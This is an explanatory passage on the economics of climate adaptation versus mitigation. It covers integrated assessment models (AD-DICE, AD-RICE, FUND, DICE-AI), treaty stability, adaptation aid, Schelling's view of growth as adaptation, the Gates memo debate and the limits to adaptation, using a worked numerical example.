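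AD-RICE, the regional version of AD-DICE, gives a similar result. When its 13 regions act alone, removing adaptation barely changes their emissions, because they cut so little in either case. When they cooperate, removing it leads to much deeper cuts. De Bruin and colleagues explain that cooperating regions also count the losses of other regions that can no longer protect themselves.

The reassuring result about adaptation in this example depends on two assumptions. The first is that each country keeps all the benefit of its own protection. If that benefit were shared equally among the ten countries, as the benefit of mitigation is, each country would underinvest in both. Mitigation and protection would each be about 0.057, and the cost would be 5.37% of GDP.

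The other assumption is that defences work against all of the damage. In Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna's model of catastrophic risk, adaptation has no effect on a disaster with an expected loss of 4% of GDP. Adding such a loss to the example, while still letting countries adapt freely to other damage, raises the bill to 5% of GDP under cooperation and 7.79% without it. The gain from cooperating is then 2.79% of GDP, seven times as large as before.

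### Building defences first

A country's defences also affect what other countries do. Suppose one of two neighbours builds very strong sea walls before either has settled its emissions policy. The other can see that this country now has little to fear from warming and will cut emissions only slightly. If the other country is still exposed, it has to cut its own emissions further to make up part of the difference.

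Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri, in *Adaptation technology and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, summarise Zehaie's 2009 analysis of this tactic. A country that adapts before choosing its emissions cuts can use its defences to make smaller cuts itself and get other countries to make larger ones. The advantage disappears if countries choose both measures at the same time or adapt afterwards, because other countries then have no earlier commitment to respond to.

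If all countries try the same tactic, they can all end up worse off. *Adaptation to climate change* (2016) models a world in which some countries coordinate and others don't, and finds that environmental costs are higher for each country, and for the world, when countries can use adaptation strategically.

Whether the tactic works depends on timing and on how damages rise with warming. It gains nothing in the ten-country example, because damages there rise in proportion to warming. Once the other countries have built their defences, a little extra warming doesn't change how much they would save by cutting another tonne, so they don't respond. If damages accelerate with warming, as in DICE, the extra warming makes further cuts more valuable to them.

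Which order of decisions is realistic depends on the kind of adaptation. *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game* (Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques, 2016) leaves out the case in which adaptation comes first, because climate negotiations historically began with emissions. That is reasonable for flow adaptation, but a country that builds a sea wall today commits itself before most future decisions on emissions.

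### Rich and poor countries

*To mitigate or to adapt* (Buob and Stephan, 2011) reverses the order, using a game in which each region acts for itself and chooses mitigation first and adaptation second. The benefits of mitigation arrive only in the future. If global mitigation lowers the marginal cost of adaptation, rich regions invest in both, while poor regions only mitigate.

This is nearly the opposite of the AD-WITCH result, in which South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa spend a far larger share of their GDP on adaptation than the United States does. The results differ partly because Buob and Stephan treat mitigation and adaptation as perfect substitutes, so a poor region can do without adaptation entirely. This assumption is hard to defend for the next few decades, because a country that faces more heatwaves in 2035 can't prevent them by closing coal plants in 2030.

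### How countries react to each other's cuts

A reaction curve shows how much a country should cut its emissions for each amount that other countries cut. In standard models without adaptation, the curve is flat or slopes down. When other countries cut more, the world warms less. If damages accelerate with warming, the next tonne emitted then does less harm, so the country can cut less. Economists call this leakage, and it discourages countries from acting first because others partly offset their cuts.

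*Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping* (Ebert and Welsch, 2011) shows that adaptation can reverse the slope, so that a country cuts its emissions more when others do. Other countries' cuts reduce its need for protection, so it builds less. With less protection, it suffers more from each further bit of warming, which gives it a reason to cut its own emissions more.

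Bayramoglu and colleagues put the two effects into one expression:

A = B_QQ + (B_xQ)² / (D_xx − B_xx)

Q is total mitigation, x is a country's own adaptation, B is the benefit the country gets from the two together, and D is the cost of adaptation. The subscripts denote second derivatives. B_QQ is the change in the marginal benefit of mitigation as total mitigation rises, and it is zero or negative. The fraction is the effect that works through adaptation, and it is always positive. It is large when mitigation and adaptation strongly affect each other's value and when the net marginal benefit of adaptation falls slowly as adaptation rises. If A is positive, the reaction curve slopes up.

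In the two-lever example, damages are linear, so B_QQ is zero. Each unit of mitigation lowers the marginal benefit of adaptation by 6, and the marginal cost of adaptation rises by 10 per unit, so A is 6²/10, or 3.6. The curve slopes up only slightly. A country chooses an mᵢ of 0.024 if the other nine do nothing and 0.036 if they choose 0.375.

An upward slope matters most for a country that moves first. Benchekroun and colleagues describe a result by Eisenack and Kähler in which a leader facing such a curve has an incentive to cut emissions on its own, because the follower will then cut more too. These cuts raise world welfare. With a downward slope, the leader would expect others to cut less in response.

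The curves fitted in AD-DICE suggest that net damages accelerate with warming even when countries choose the best level of protection. An extra degree then costs 1.3% of output at 2.5°C and 1.8% at 4°C. If warming rises roughly in proportion to emissions, cuts elsewhere therefore reduce a country's reason to cut, and its reaction curve slopes down. The same holds in DICE, where damages also accelerate. Real reaction curves could in theory slope up if each extra degree did less net damage than the last, but neither model supports this.

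Better defences in one country can also affect the rest of the world. Ebert and Welsch, in *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems*, conclude that improving a country's ability to adapt has strategic significance. In the ten-country example, a country that became perfectly protected would stop cutting emissions, and the other nine would face slightly more warming.

### How many countries join a treaty

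No world government can force countries to cut emissions, so a climate treaty has to be in the interest of each member. Barrett (2020), in *Dikes versus Windmills*, argues that economists and diplomats already have a good enough answer to how far emissions should be cut, and that it is more important to learn how countries can reach and enforce an agreement. In Barrett's model, each country chooses whether to cut emissions and whether to adapt. The model offers another perspective on the problem but does not neatly solve it.

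Most studies of treaties use a two-stage game. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the emissions cuts that are best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In the ten-country example, the stable treaty has three members whether or not countries can adapt. A fourth country would do better to stay out, because it would have to cut emissions far more as a member and already benefits from the other three countries' cuts. Without adaptation, the treaty lowers the average cost from 5.66% of GDP to 5.49%, which is 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. With adaptation, it lowers the average cost from 4.14% to 4.11%, which is 8% of the possible gain.

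Bayramoglu and colleagues ran thousands of simulations with ten countries, varying the costs and benefits. The table shows how many countries joined the stable treaty.

| Damages | Reaction curve with adaptation | Simulations | Members without adaptation | Members with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Slopes up | 2,620 | 3 | 3 in 2,616 cases, all 10 in 4 |
| Accelerating | Slopes up | 18,676 | 2 | 3 |
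| Accelerating | Slopes up more strongly | 3,967 | 2 | 3 in 3,961 cases, all 10 in 6 |
| Accelerating | Slopes down | 1,701 | 2 | No treaty in 1,596 cases, 2 in 105 |

They conclude that adaptation can lead to larger treaties if it makes reaction curves slope up, because outsiders then match the members' cuts instead of offsetting them. When the curve slopes down, as it seems to in AD-DICE, adaptation usually destroys even the treaty between two countries. The last row comes from one set of invented cost and benefit figures, so it doesn't prove this would happen in every such case.

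All ten countries join the treaty in only ten of the simulations, and cooperation adds little when they do. In the four cases with linear damages, a treaty among all ten raises total welfare by 1.4% compared with each country acting alone. With the same costs and benefits but no adaptation, a treaty of just three countries raises it by 50%. The percentages differ so much partly because, when countries act alone, their total gain over doing nothing is about five times as large if they can adapt.

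Benchekroun and colleagues are more optimistic, even though reaction curves in their model slope down. They assume that damages rise with the square of global emissions and that adaptation makes this rise less steep. They study what happens when adaptation gets cheaper, rather than comparing treaties with and without it, and find that a country then gains less by leaving a treaty that includes every country.

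The same thing happens in the ten-country example. Without adaptation, a country that leaves a full treaty lowers its bill from 4.20% of GDP to 3.07%, assuming that the other nine stay together and adjust their emissions cuts. With adaptation, its bill falls from 3.75% to 3.40%. The saving from leaving shrinks from 1.13% of GDP to 0.35%, but it is still positive, so the treaty still collapses unless something else keeps countries in it.

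Benchekroun and colleagues include a fixed cost of staying outside the treaty, such as trade penalties or a damaged reputation. In the example, if leaving cost a country 0.5% of GDP, all ten countries would stay in the treaty with adaptation, but not without it. Much of the disagreement with Bayramoglu and colleagues' pessimistic case therefore arises because the two groups study different questions. Adaptation can help penalties hold a full treaty together and still leave countries unwilling to form even a small treaty without penalties.

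Cheaper adaptation can also raise the gains from cooperation in Benchekroun and colleagues' model, whereas adaptation reduces them in the ten-country example. When damages are very steep, countries in their model cut almost all of their emissions even when acting alone, so a treaty can add little. Cheaper adaptation then makes damages less steep, which increases what countries can gain by cooperating. In the example, countries acting alone never cut warming by more than 6%, so adaptation only reduces what a treaty could save.

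The way adaptation enters the damage equation can also change the result. Rubio (2018), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, compared two models. In one, more countries cooperate when the gains from full cooperation are larger, while in the other, the only stable treaty has three members however large those gains are. Rubio concludes that upward-sloping reaction curves can help a treaty but are not enough to increase participation.

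Rohrer and Rubio (2023), in *The Strategic Role of Adaptation in International Environmental Agreements*, find that a treaty among all countries is stable if they choose adaptation before emissions and the treaty covers both. The treaty is stable even when its benefits are large, which is unusual in this literature. One plausible reason is that members who adapt together can threaten a deserter. If a country leaves, the rest can build stronger defences and cut emissions less, which leaves the deserter with fewer cuts to free-ride on. A treaty that covers only emissions or only adaptation attracts few members in their model. Few governments would accept a treaty that set both their emissions and their flood defences, and those that countries have signed are quite different.

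### Paying for another country's adaptation

Rich countries could also pay for adaptation in poor ones. Banda (2019) cites estimates that adaptation in developing countries could cost $280–500 billion a year by 2050. De Bruin and colleagues used AD-RICE to study who would pay whom and how the payments would affect protection and emissions.

If a country already spends the best amount on adaptation, foreign money for adaptation makes it richer but no better protected. Suppose a country in the two-lever example spends the best amount, 0.70% of GDP, and receives another 0.30% that it may use only for adaptation. Each dollar spent on protection beyond 0.70% would prevent less than a dollar of damage, so the government cuts its own adaptation spending to 0.40% and uses the 0.30% it saves for schools, roads or consumption. De Bruin and colleagues call this full crowding out.

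Foreign money does increase total adaptation if the recipient is spending too little, as long as the total stays within the best amount for the recipient. If the recipient can afford only half that amount, 0.35% of GDP, its protection level is 0.26 instead of 0.375, and its next dollar would prevent $1.42 of damage. Poor countries often find it hard to borrow, so this case may be more relevant than the one with full crowding out.

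A donor that cares only about itself won't pay in either case, because AD-RICE assumes that a region's adaptation has no effect on anyone else's damages. Such a donor might even prefer its neighbours to remain exposed, since better-protected countries have less reason to cut emissions. De Bruin and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of cooperation in which transfers do happen, and don't let recipients cut their own adaptation spending in response.

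| | Regions compensate each other for climate damages | Regions also care about differences in income |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of payments | From regions with low damages to regions with high damages | From rich regions to poor ones |
| Donors, with the best adaptation everywhere | Russia and China | United States, Japan and other high-income countries |
| Size of payments | Small | Much larger |
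| Effect on global emissions | A slight increase | A considerable increase |

The surprising choice of Russia and China follows from the rule in the first column, which is based only on who suffers most from warming, not on income. Under this rule, even the United States and Europe receive payments. If developing regions can spend only half the best amount on adaptation, payments under this rule grow, Eastern Europe and other high-income countries also become donors, and the money goes to developing regions such as India and Africa.

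Under the second rule, much of the money goes to Africa, and the payments are largely development aid. De Bruin and colleagues warn that this rule can mislead anyone interested only in climate policy, because the planner would send money to poor regions even if the climate weren't changing.

The recipient of a transfer can spend it on emissions cuts or on new factories that emit more, while the donor has less to spend on either. Donors can also use transfers to help vulnerable regions, which partly replaces helping them through emissions cuts. In the simulations, transfers reduce total mitigation. De Bruin and colleagues attribute the larger increase in emissions under the second rule to over-investment in adaptation, which leaves recipients with little reason to cut emissions. Africa is the exception and uses part of its extra income to reduce its emissions.

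This doesn't show that adaptation aid is a mistake, since in both cases the planner chooses the transfers because they raise its measure of world welfare. De Bruin and colleagues consider their model of cooperation too stylised for the numbers to guide policy. It leaves out historical responsibility for emissions, one of the main arguments poor countries make for the payments. AD-RICE also treats all adaptation as a flow, so a donor in the model can't pay for a sea wall that keeps protecting the recipient after the aid stops.

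## Economic growth as a form of adaptation

Donors can help a poor country cope with warming by paying for sea walls or for general development, such as clinics, power lines and factories. The American economist Thomas Schelling suspected that general development would often protect people better. In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, an online economics library, he wrote of developing countries that "their best defense against climate change will be their own continued development." In a 1992 article, he warned against picturing the future climate striking poor societies as they are today. If incomes in developing countries kept growing as they had for 40 years, he argued, their people would depend less on farming, have better health and have more money for adapting.

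Schelling did not dismiss emissions cuts, and accepted that a sudden shift in ocean currents could prove the mild forecasts of the time wrong. His concern was how best to spend the money. If rich countries had $200 billion a year to spend on benefiting poor countries 50 years later, he expected the poor countries to ask for the money immediately.

The debate since then has often mixed up three claims, which need different evidence:

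- **Growth reduces vulnerability.** This needs evidence that people who become richer lose less from the same weather, and that their income is the reason.
- **Aid does more good per dollar than emissions cuts.** This needs the costs and benefits of both in the same units, including benefits to people not yet born.
- **Growth can replace emissions cuts.** This needs evidence that richer societies could cope with the much higher temperatures that uncontrolled emissions would bring.

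Schelling thought it almost obvious that growth reduces vulnerability, and he raised the comparison with aid as an open question. The claim that growth can replace emissions cuts is stronger than either of these positions.

### Why richer people lose less

Schelling's main example was farming, which provided less than 3% of output in the United States but a living for 30% or more of the population in much of the developing world. He calculated that if American farm productivity fell by a third over 50 years, the country would reach its expected 2050 income in 2051. The calculation values food at its normal price, so it understates the harm from a shortage severe enough to raise food prices worldwide.

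Higher incomes also pay for stronger houses, electric fans and medical care. In remarks reported by Newswise, Schelling later emphasised hunger, because undernourished children are more likely to die of the diseases that a warmer climate can spread. Governments in richer countries can collect more tax and spend it on drains and hospitals. AD-WITCH represents part of this effect of growth as generic capacity, which rises with productivity. In Carleton and colleagues' projections, income growth more than halves the deaths from warming.

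Growth can also change how people farm, which in theory could make farming either more or less sensitive to climate. Irrigation equipment can make up for a bad climate, while other investments may pay off only in a good one. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this with land values in the United States, Brazil and India, and found that farming became less sensitive to climate as countries developed.

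Leaving farming altogether may be harder than Schelling expected. In a 2025 study, the economist Ishan Nath found that heat reduces productivity less in factories and services than on farms, so hot countries would gain by importing more food. But trade barriers force many poor countries to grow most of their own food, so they need more farm workers when yields fall.

### Less damage or a smaller share of income

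Economists describe the effect of growth on damage with an income elasticity, the percentage change in damage when income rises by 1%. In DICE, damage is a share of output that depends only on temperature, so the elasticity is 1 and doubling income doubles the damage. With an elasticity between 0 and 1, growth raises damage in dollars but lowers it as a share of income. Growth reduces damage in dollars only if the elasticity is negative.

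Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate*, reports that FUND is the only model that consistently lets vulnerability fall as income rises. Nordhaus once told Tol that DICE keeps vulnerability constant because the model might have several local optima if growth raised emissions but reduced vulnerability. A computer search could then settle on the wrong one. Tol reran the 2016 version of DICE with falling vulnerability and found a single optimum.

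Some economists assume that growth makes societies more vulnerable to climate change. Richer people can buy more cars and clothes but not more coral reefs, so they may put a higher value on the nature that warming destroys. The assumed link between growth and vulnerability has a large effect on climate policy. Tol finds that the social cost of carbon is about $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide lower when vulnerability falls with growth than when it is constant, and about $16 higher when vulnerability rises.

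### Testing the conjecture in FUND

*Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development* (Anthoff and Tol, 2011) used FUND to calculate income elasticities for 16 regions from 2010 to 2100. The model has separate equations for farming, several diseases, sea-level rise, storms and other impacts, and each responds differently to income. A region's elasticity therefore depends on which impacts cause most of its damage.

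| Region | 2010 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.60 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| North Africa | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| United States | not reported | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| South Asia | net gain from warming | net gain from warming | net gain from warming | 1.19 |

In sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, 1% more income reduces climate damage by 0.6%. Malaria and diarrhoea cause much of the damage there, and deaths from both fall quickly as basic health care improves. By 2040 in the model, the region has escaped extreme poverty and already made most of these gains, and extra income raises damage in dollars. Growth reduces net damages in only one other region, the former Soviet Union, and only in the first decade.

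Anthoff and Tol conclude that the conjecture holds for very poor societies but not in general. They also point out that every poor region grows quickly in their scenario. If some regions stayed poor, growth could remain their best protection for much longer.

The calculation uses a single model, FUND, which leaves out catastrophes, and some of its inputs look doubtful. FUND gives South Asia a net gain from warming until after 2050, while Carleton and colleagues project heavy loss of life in India and Pakistan by the end of the century. The result for Africa is better supported, because malaria and diarrhoea are clearly diseases of poverty.

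Tol and Hadi Dowlatabadi used FUND in 2001 to study how emissions cuts affect malaria. Emissions cuts in rich countries slow warming, but their cost can slow growth in the poor countries that trade with them. In the simulations, slower growth could cause more malaria deaths than slower warming prevented. The result depends on how much emissions cuts slow growth in Africa, and the fall in the price of clean energy since 2001 has weakened that effect.

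### Deaths and losses in disasters

Disasters offer evidence from outside the models. Matthew Kahn's 2005 study of 73 countries found that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. Comparisons like this can't show that income itself saves lives, because rich countries also tend to have better governments.

Bangladesh shows that deaths can fall sharply in a country that is still poor. According to Tol, storms and floods there used to kill hundreds of thousands of people at a time and now kill hundreds, mainly because of early warnings and shelters. Tol also attributes a halving of malaria deaths across Africa to bed nets. Foreign donors paid for much of both programmes. They are strong examples of what well-chosen aid can do, but they are only weak evidence that growth in general works as adaptation, since a warning system doesn't require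 a rich population.

The shelters in Bangladesh protect people but not their houses and fields, so material damage from floods remains a major problem. Economic growth adds to the property at risk. If a town doubles the value of its buildings and better construction lowers the share lost in a flood from 10% to 7%, the loss in dollars still rises by 40%.

### Factories or flood defences

A poor country also has to choose between investments that raise income and investments that protect it. Productive capital, such as factories and roads, adds to output but is vulnerable to climate damage. Adaptive capital, such as flood defences, reduces that damage but adds nothing to output if the climate is stable.

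Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and climate change destroys 5% of that. Another $1 billion of factories would add $100 million a year, or $95 million after climate losses. If the first $1 billion of defences prevents a tenth of all damage, it saves $500 million a year, so the country should build the defences first. If damage were only 0.5% of output, the same defences would save $50 million and the factories would be the better investment. The two investments return about the same when damage is about 1% of output.

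Growth then raises the value of the defences. If output doubles to $200 billion and damage stays at 5% of output, the same walls save $1 billion a year, while another $1 billion of factories adds no more output than before. Later defences protect less valuable places, so the country should not keep putting all its money into defences.

Using a growth model, Antony Millner and Simon Dietz found in 2015 that investing nothing in adaptation is unlikely to be the best policy. When they applied the model to sub-Saharan Africa, adaptive capital grew faster than productive capital over the coming decades in most of the cases they tried. Schelling's advice to invest in development is therefore incomplete, because a growing country has more to protect and must spend some of its investment on protecting it.

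### Aid compared with emissions cuts

According to Tol, only three papers have directly studied the trade-off between cutting emissions and reducing vulnerability abroad, and all three used FUND. They found that a dollar spent on development aid reduced climate damage more than a dollar spent on cutting emissions in some countries and circumstances, but certainly not in all.

These studies treated aid as a simple transfer of income, and Tol, who wrote or co-wrote all three, thinks they could either understate or overstate its benefits. Leaving out targeted programmes such as bed nets and storm shelters probably made aid look worse than it is. The studies also assumed that donors would pay for steady progress, which may be too optimistic. For example, funding for the Great Green Wall, a plan to stop the spread of deserts in Africa, either vanished or was misspent.

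The comparison also depends on how much weight a planner gives to future people. Schelling found it strange that rich countries would give up a per cent or two of their income for Indians 50 to 100 years later, who would probably be much better off, but not a tenth of that for Indians alive at the time. One reply is that emitters cause climate change and therefore owe something to its victims. Tol argues that this doesn't resolve the puzzle, because rich countries also harm poor people by keeping migrants out. Even if the reply shows that emitters should pay, it doesn't show that they should pay for mitigation, since a victim might prefer a clinic to a slightly cooler climate.

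### The Gates memo

Bill Gates, a major funder of global health, revived the argument shortly before the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. In *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), he wrote that "development is adaptation" and urged governments to judge climate spending by its effect on human welfare. Rich countries were cutting aid at the time, and the vaccine fund Gavi faced a 25% drop in funding over five years. Gavi had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little over $1,000 per death prevented.

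Gates also cited a Climate Impact Lab finding that the growth expected in poor countries cuts projected climate deaths by more than half. He inferred that faster growth would save even more people. Carleton and colleagues' projections show a similar drop, but they assume the same warming with and without growth, so they support his inference only if faster growth adds little to emissions.

In the memo, Gates called every tenth of a degree of avoided warming hugely beneficial and wanted more investment to make clean technology as cheap as fossil fuels. He did not argue that growth can replace emissions cuts, but he complained that near-term emissions goals were taking money from better uses. Mike Hulme, a geographer who has long criticised climate alarmism, agreed with all three of the memo's "truths" in a reply also titled *Three Tough Truths About Climate*.

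The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made the most detailed criticism in *On the Gates climate memo* (2025). He agreed that the aid cuts were a catastrophe and that the poorest countries should put adaptation ahead of mitigation. But he argued that the world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, overwhelmingly in middle- and high-income countries, and that a government that cancels solar panel subsidies at home is unlikely to send the savings to African clinics. He also argued that emissions cuts are a hedge, because a path expected to produce 2.7°C of warming could produce 3.7°C or more if the climate responds strongly.

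In a panel discussion transcribed in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe objected to treating climate change as one of several problems to be dealt with in turn. She compared poverty, hunger and disease to buckets that people are trying to fill, and climate change to a hole in every bucket. The comparison fairly represents how warming worsens other problems, but it doesn't show how to divide money between addressing climate change and reducing poverty, hunger and disease.

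Gates and Hausfather disagree less than the reaction suggested. Both want money already meant for the poorest countries to go where it helps people most, and both question limits on lending for fossil fuel projects there. They differ over whether cutting other climate spending would free money for aid, which depends more on politics than on economics. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary adds that any division of limited funds between mitigation and adaptation implies a judgement about the value of future lives relative to present ones. Gates's figure for vaccines isn't enough to make that judgement, because the memo gives no comparable cost per life for emissions cuts.

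### Why growth can't simply replace emissions cuts

The two-lever example shows how much growth could reduce the need for mitigation. In the DICE test with falling vulnerability, Tol used the equivalent of an income elasticity of 0.64, taken from research on disaster losses. At that value, doubling income lowers gross damages from 6% of GDP to 4.7%. The table assumes that mitigation and adaptation cost the same share of GDP as before, and that damage rises in proportion to warming.

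| Income | Warming without mitigation | Gross damages (% of GDP) | Best m and best P | Total bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6.0 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 4.7 | 0.32 | 3.19 |
| Doubled | 28% higher | 6.0 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Doubled | 50% higher | 7.0 | 0.41 | 4.12 |

If growth causes no extra warming, the planner cuts emissions slightly less. If growth raises warming by 28%, the benefit disappears, and at 50%, the richer society should cut emissions more than the poorer one. People are still much better off than before, because they have twice the income and lose only a little more of it.

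Very large increases in income would not remove the case for mitigation either. In the scenario that Anthoff and Tol used, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa rises 8.5-fold between 2010 and 2100. If everyone in the example became 8.5 times richer with no extra warming, the best m would fall only to 0.22. Lowering it to 0.1 would take more than a hundredfold increase in income.

Warming may also slow the growth that is supposed to protect people. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, compared hotter and cooler years within countries over half a century. They found that higher temperatures substantially reduce growth in poor countries and harm industry and political stability as well as farming. If warming cut a country's growth from 3% a year to 2.5%, its income after 50 years would be 22% lower. Given the elasticity above, the share of its income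 lost to climate damage would also be about 9% larger. Like other panel studies, this one may overstate the harm from a lasting change in temperature, but a planner who assumes that warming won't affect growth could overestimate future income.

Averages can hide people who don't benefit from growth. Gates notes that the 30 least developed countries have an eighth of the world's people but produce about a third of 1% of its output. If climate change destroyed half their income, world GDP would fall by less than 0.2%. The loss would barely change the total in a model that adds up dollars, and strong growth elsewhere would easily offset it.

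How quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones also affects the best climate policy everywhere. *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2019) shows that the rate of catch-up can matter as much as the ethical weight placed on future generations, which has dominated the debate. If poor countries grow more slowly than standard models assume, more people will still be vulnerable when the worst warming arrives, so stronger emissions cuts are worthwhile now.

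### Artificial intelligence as growth and protection

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) built a version of DICE in which one investment both raises output and reduces climate damage. Their model, DICE-AI, has a separate artificial intelligence sector with its own capital stock. More AI output speeds up technical progress and automates more work. AI capital also improves adaptation, for example through better flood forecasts and storm warnings.

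The damage equation is

D = [(1 − a₃) + a₃(K₀/K)^a₄] × a₁T^a₂

D is damage as a share of output, T is warming, K is the stock of AI capital, and K₀ is its starting level. The expression a₁T^a₂ is the ordinary DICE damage function, and the part in square brackets is the share of damage that remains after AI-assisted adaptation. With a₃ = 0.42 and a₄ = 0.1736, the equation gives the following results.

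| AI capital compared with its starting level | Damage prevented | Damage at 3°C (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 14% | 2.7 |
| 54 times | 21% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 42% | 1.8 |

Ye and colleagues based the 42% ceiling on a sector-by-sector estimate of what AI could achieve and assumed that AI capital would reach half of that ceiling by 2050. Neither figure comes from observed reductions in damage.

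They then compared two futures under today's weak climate policies. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the second, AI brings a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

| Current climate policies | No separate AI sector | Modest AI growth | Industrial revolution |
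|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Social cost of carbon, 2050 ($ per tonne) | 166 | 126 | 425 |
| Social cost of carbon, 2100 ($ per tonne) | 492 | 376 | 4,107 |

With modest growth, the social cost of carbon in 2025 is $61, compared with $84 in the model without AI. Adaptation accounts for almost all of the difference, since the cost is $83 when Ye and colleagues switch adaptation off. The lower value is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about the 42% ceiling and how quickly AI approaches it.

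In the industrial-revolution case, the extra emissions outweigh the protection from AI capital. Data centres and their equipment add about 40 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and faster growth in the rest of the economy adds another 21 billion. AI also helps other industries save energy, but it would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90% to offset all the extra emissions. A larger economy also has more to lose at any given temperature. DICE-AI keeps the income elasticity of 1 from DICE, so only AI capital, not higher income itself, makes people less vulnerable. If Schelling was right that higher income also makes people less vulnerable, the model overstates the damage to this much richer world.

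Ye and colleagues measured the harm from AI's extra warming as a permanent loss of consumption.

| Loss of consumption | Modest AI growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies, no AI-assisted adaptation | 2.73% | 25.73% |
| Current policies, with adaptation | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Optimal carbon tax, no adaptation | 0.58% | 2.47% |
| Optimal carbon tax, with adaptation | 0.28% | 0.99% |

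A carbon tax prevents far more of the loss than adaptation does, especially when growth is fast. The two are also substitutes, because in the modest case adaptation saves 1.14% of consumption without the tax but only 0.30% with it.

AI has a net economic benefit whether it brings modest growth or an industrial revolution. Under current policies, climate costs offset about a fifth of its economic gains in the modest-growth case and a quarter in the industrial-revolution case. With an optimal carbon tax, they offset less than 4% in either case. The amount of growth also affects how far the optimal policy cuts emissions. Without AI, that policy leaves 23% of emissions in place in 2100, with a carbon tax of $356 per tonne that year. With modest AI growth, it cuts emissions less because adaptation lowers the harm from each tonne, and the tax is $291. In the industrial-revolution case, the tax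 rises to $557 and the optimal policy eliminates emissions.

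## Limits to adaptation and the damage that remains

DICE-AI caps the share of damage that adaptation can prevent at 42%, but most of the other models have no such ceiling. Their planners stop adapting only when further protection costs more than it saves. The assumption that they can always buy more protection works well enough for sea walls around a rich city, but badly for a coral reef, which nobody can move to cooler water at any price.

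### Soft and hard limits

People reach a limit to adaptation when they can no longer protect something they value from a risk they find intolerable. The limit is soft if protection exists but is out of reach for now, usually for lack of money or working institutions, and hard if no protection exists. The *Summary for Policymakers* on climate impacts, from the IPCC's sixth assessment, gives examples of both.

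| Warming | Soft limits | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Already reached | Small farmers on several continents; households on low-lying coasts in Australasia and on small islands | Some warm-water coral reefs, coastal wetlands, rainforests, and polar and mountain ecosystems |
| Above 1.5°C | – | Possibly fresh water on small islands and in regions that depend on meltwater |
| By 2°C | Several staple crops in many growing areas, especially in the tropics | – |
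| By 3°C | Some water management measures in many regions | Some water management measures in parts of Europe |

The IPCC has high confidence in the entries on ecosystems and crops, and medium confidence in the rest.

Whether a limit is hard can depend on what people want to protect. If the sea covers an island, its residents can stay safe by moving, but they face a hard limit to adaptation if they want to keep living there.

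Heat also has hard and soft limits. When the air is too hot and humid for sweat to cool the body, even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually die. This is close to a hard limit for farm and construction workers, who can't do their jobs indoors. It is a soft limit for a family at home, because an air conditioner would keep them alive if they could afford it and the power stayed on.

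Money and better institutions can remove a soft limit, but only mitigation can prevent the harm beyond a hard one. Warming can also tighten soft limits, because climate damage uses up money that poor countries need to adapt. Some defences push ecosystems towards their own limits. The IPCC warns, for example, that hard flood defences take away space that natural processes need.

### How the equations treat limits

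AD-DICE has no hard limit on adaptation. A planner in the model who spent 11.5% of output could prevent all climate damage, including the loss of species that no adaptation could save in reality.

The damage equation in AD-MERGE 2.0 puts no hard limit on adaptation. It divides gross damages by 1 + PT, where PT is total protection, so residual damages approach zero as spending rises, though the cost soon becomes absurd. Preventing 90% of the damage takes a PT of 9, and preventing 99% takes a PT of 99. If the planner increases stock and flow adaptation in step, going from 90% to 99% multiplies spending by about 13 in Japan and South Korea, 78 in the United States and nearly 3,000 in Mexico.

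Amirmoeini and colleagues estimated a maximum level of adaptation, the point where costs become extremely high, and used it to calibrate the curves. They leave explicit modelling of limits to future work.

A modeller who wants a hard limit has to add one. The simplest way is to cap P. Another is to let adaptation lose its effect as the planet warms, as de Bruin and Dellink do with this equation:

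RD = GD × [1 − P(1 − T/x)]

RD and GD are residual and gross damages, T is warming, and x is the warming at which adaptation stops working altogether. If x is 5°C, adaptation with a P of 0.4 prevents only 20% of gross damages at 2.5°C and none at 5°C. Modellers can also treat some damage as a separate loss that adaptation never reduces.

### A cap on protection and a loss beyond its reach

In the two-lever example, a cap on P and a loss that adaptation can't reduce have very different effects. If P can't exceed 0.3, the best m is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Without the cap, but with an added loss of 2(1 − m) that only mitigation can lower, the best m is 0.69 and the best P is 0.19, the same as with a new risk of that size that adaptation can't reduce.

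| Change to the example | Best m | Best P | Total bill (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| P can't exceed 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 3.77 |
| No adaptation possible | 0.60 | 0 | 4.20 |
| Adaptation can't reduce 2 of the original 6 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 4.05 |
| Extra loss of 2 that adaptation can't reduce | 0.69 | 0.19 | 4.69 |

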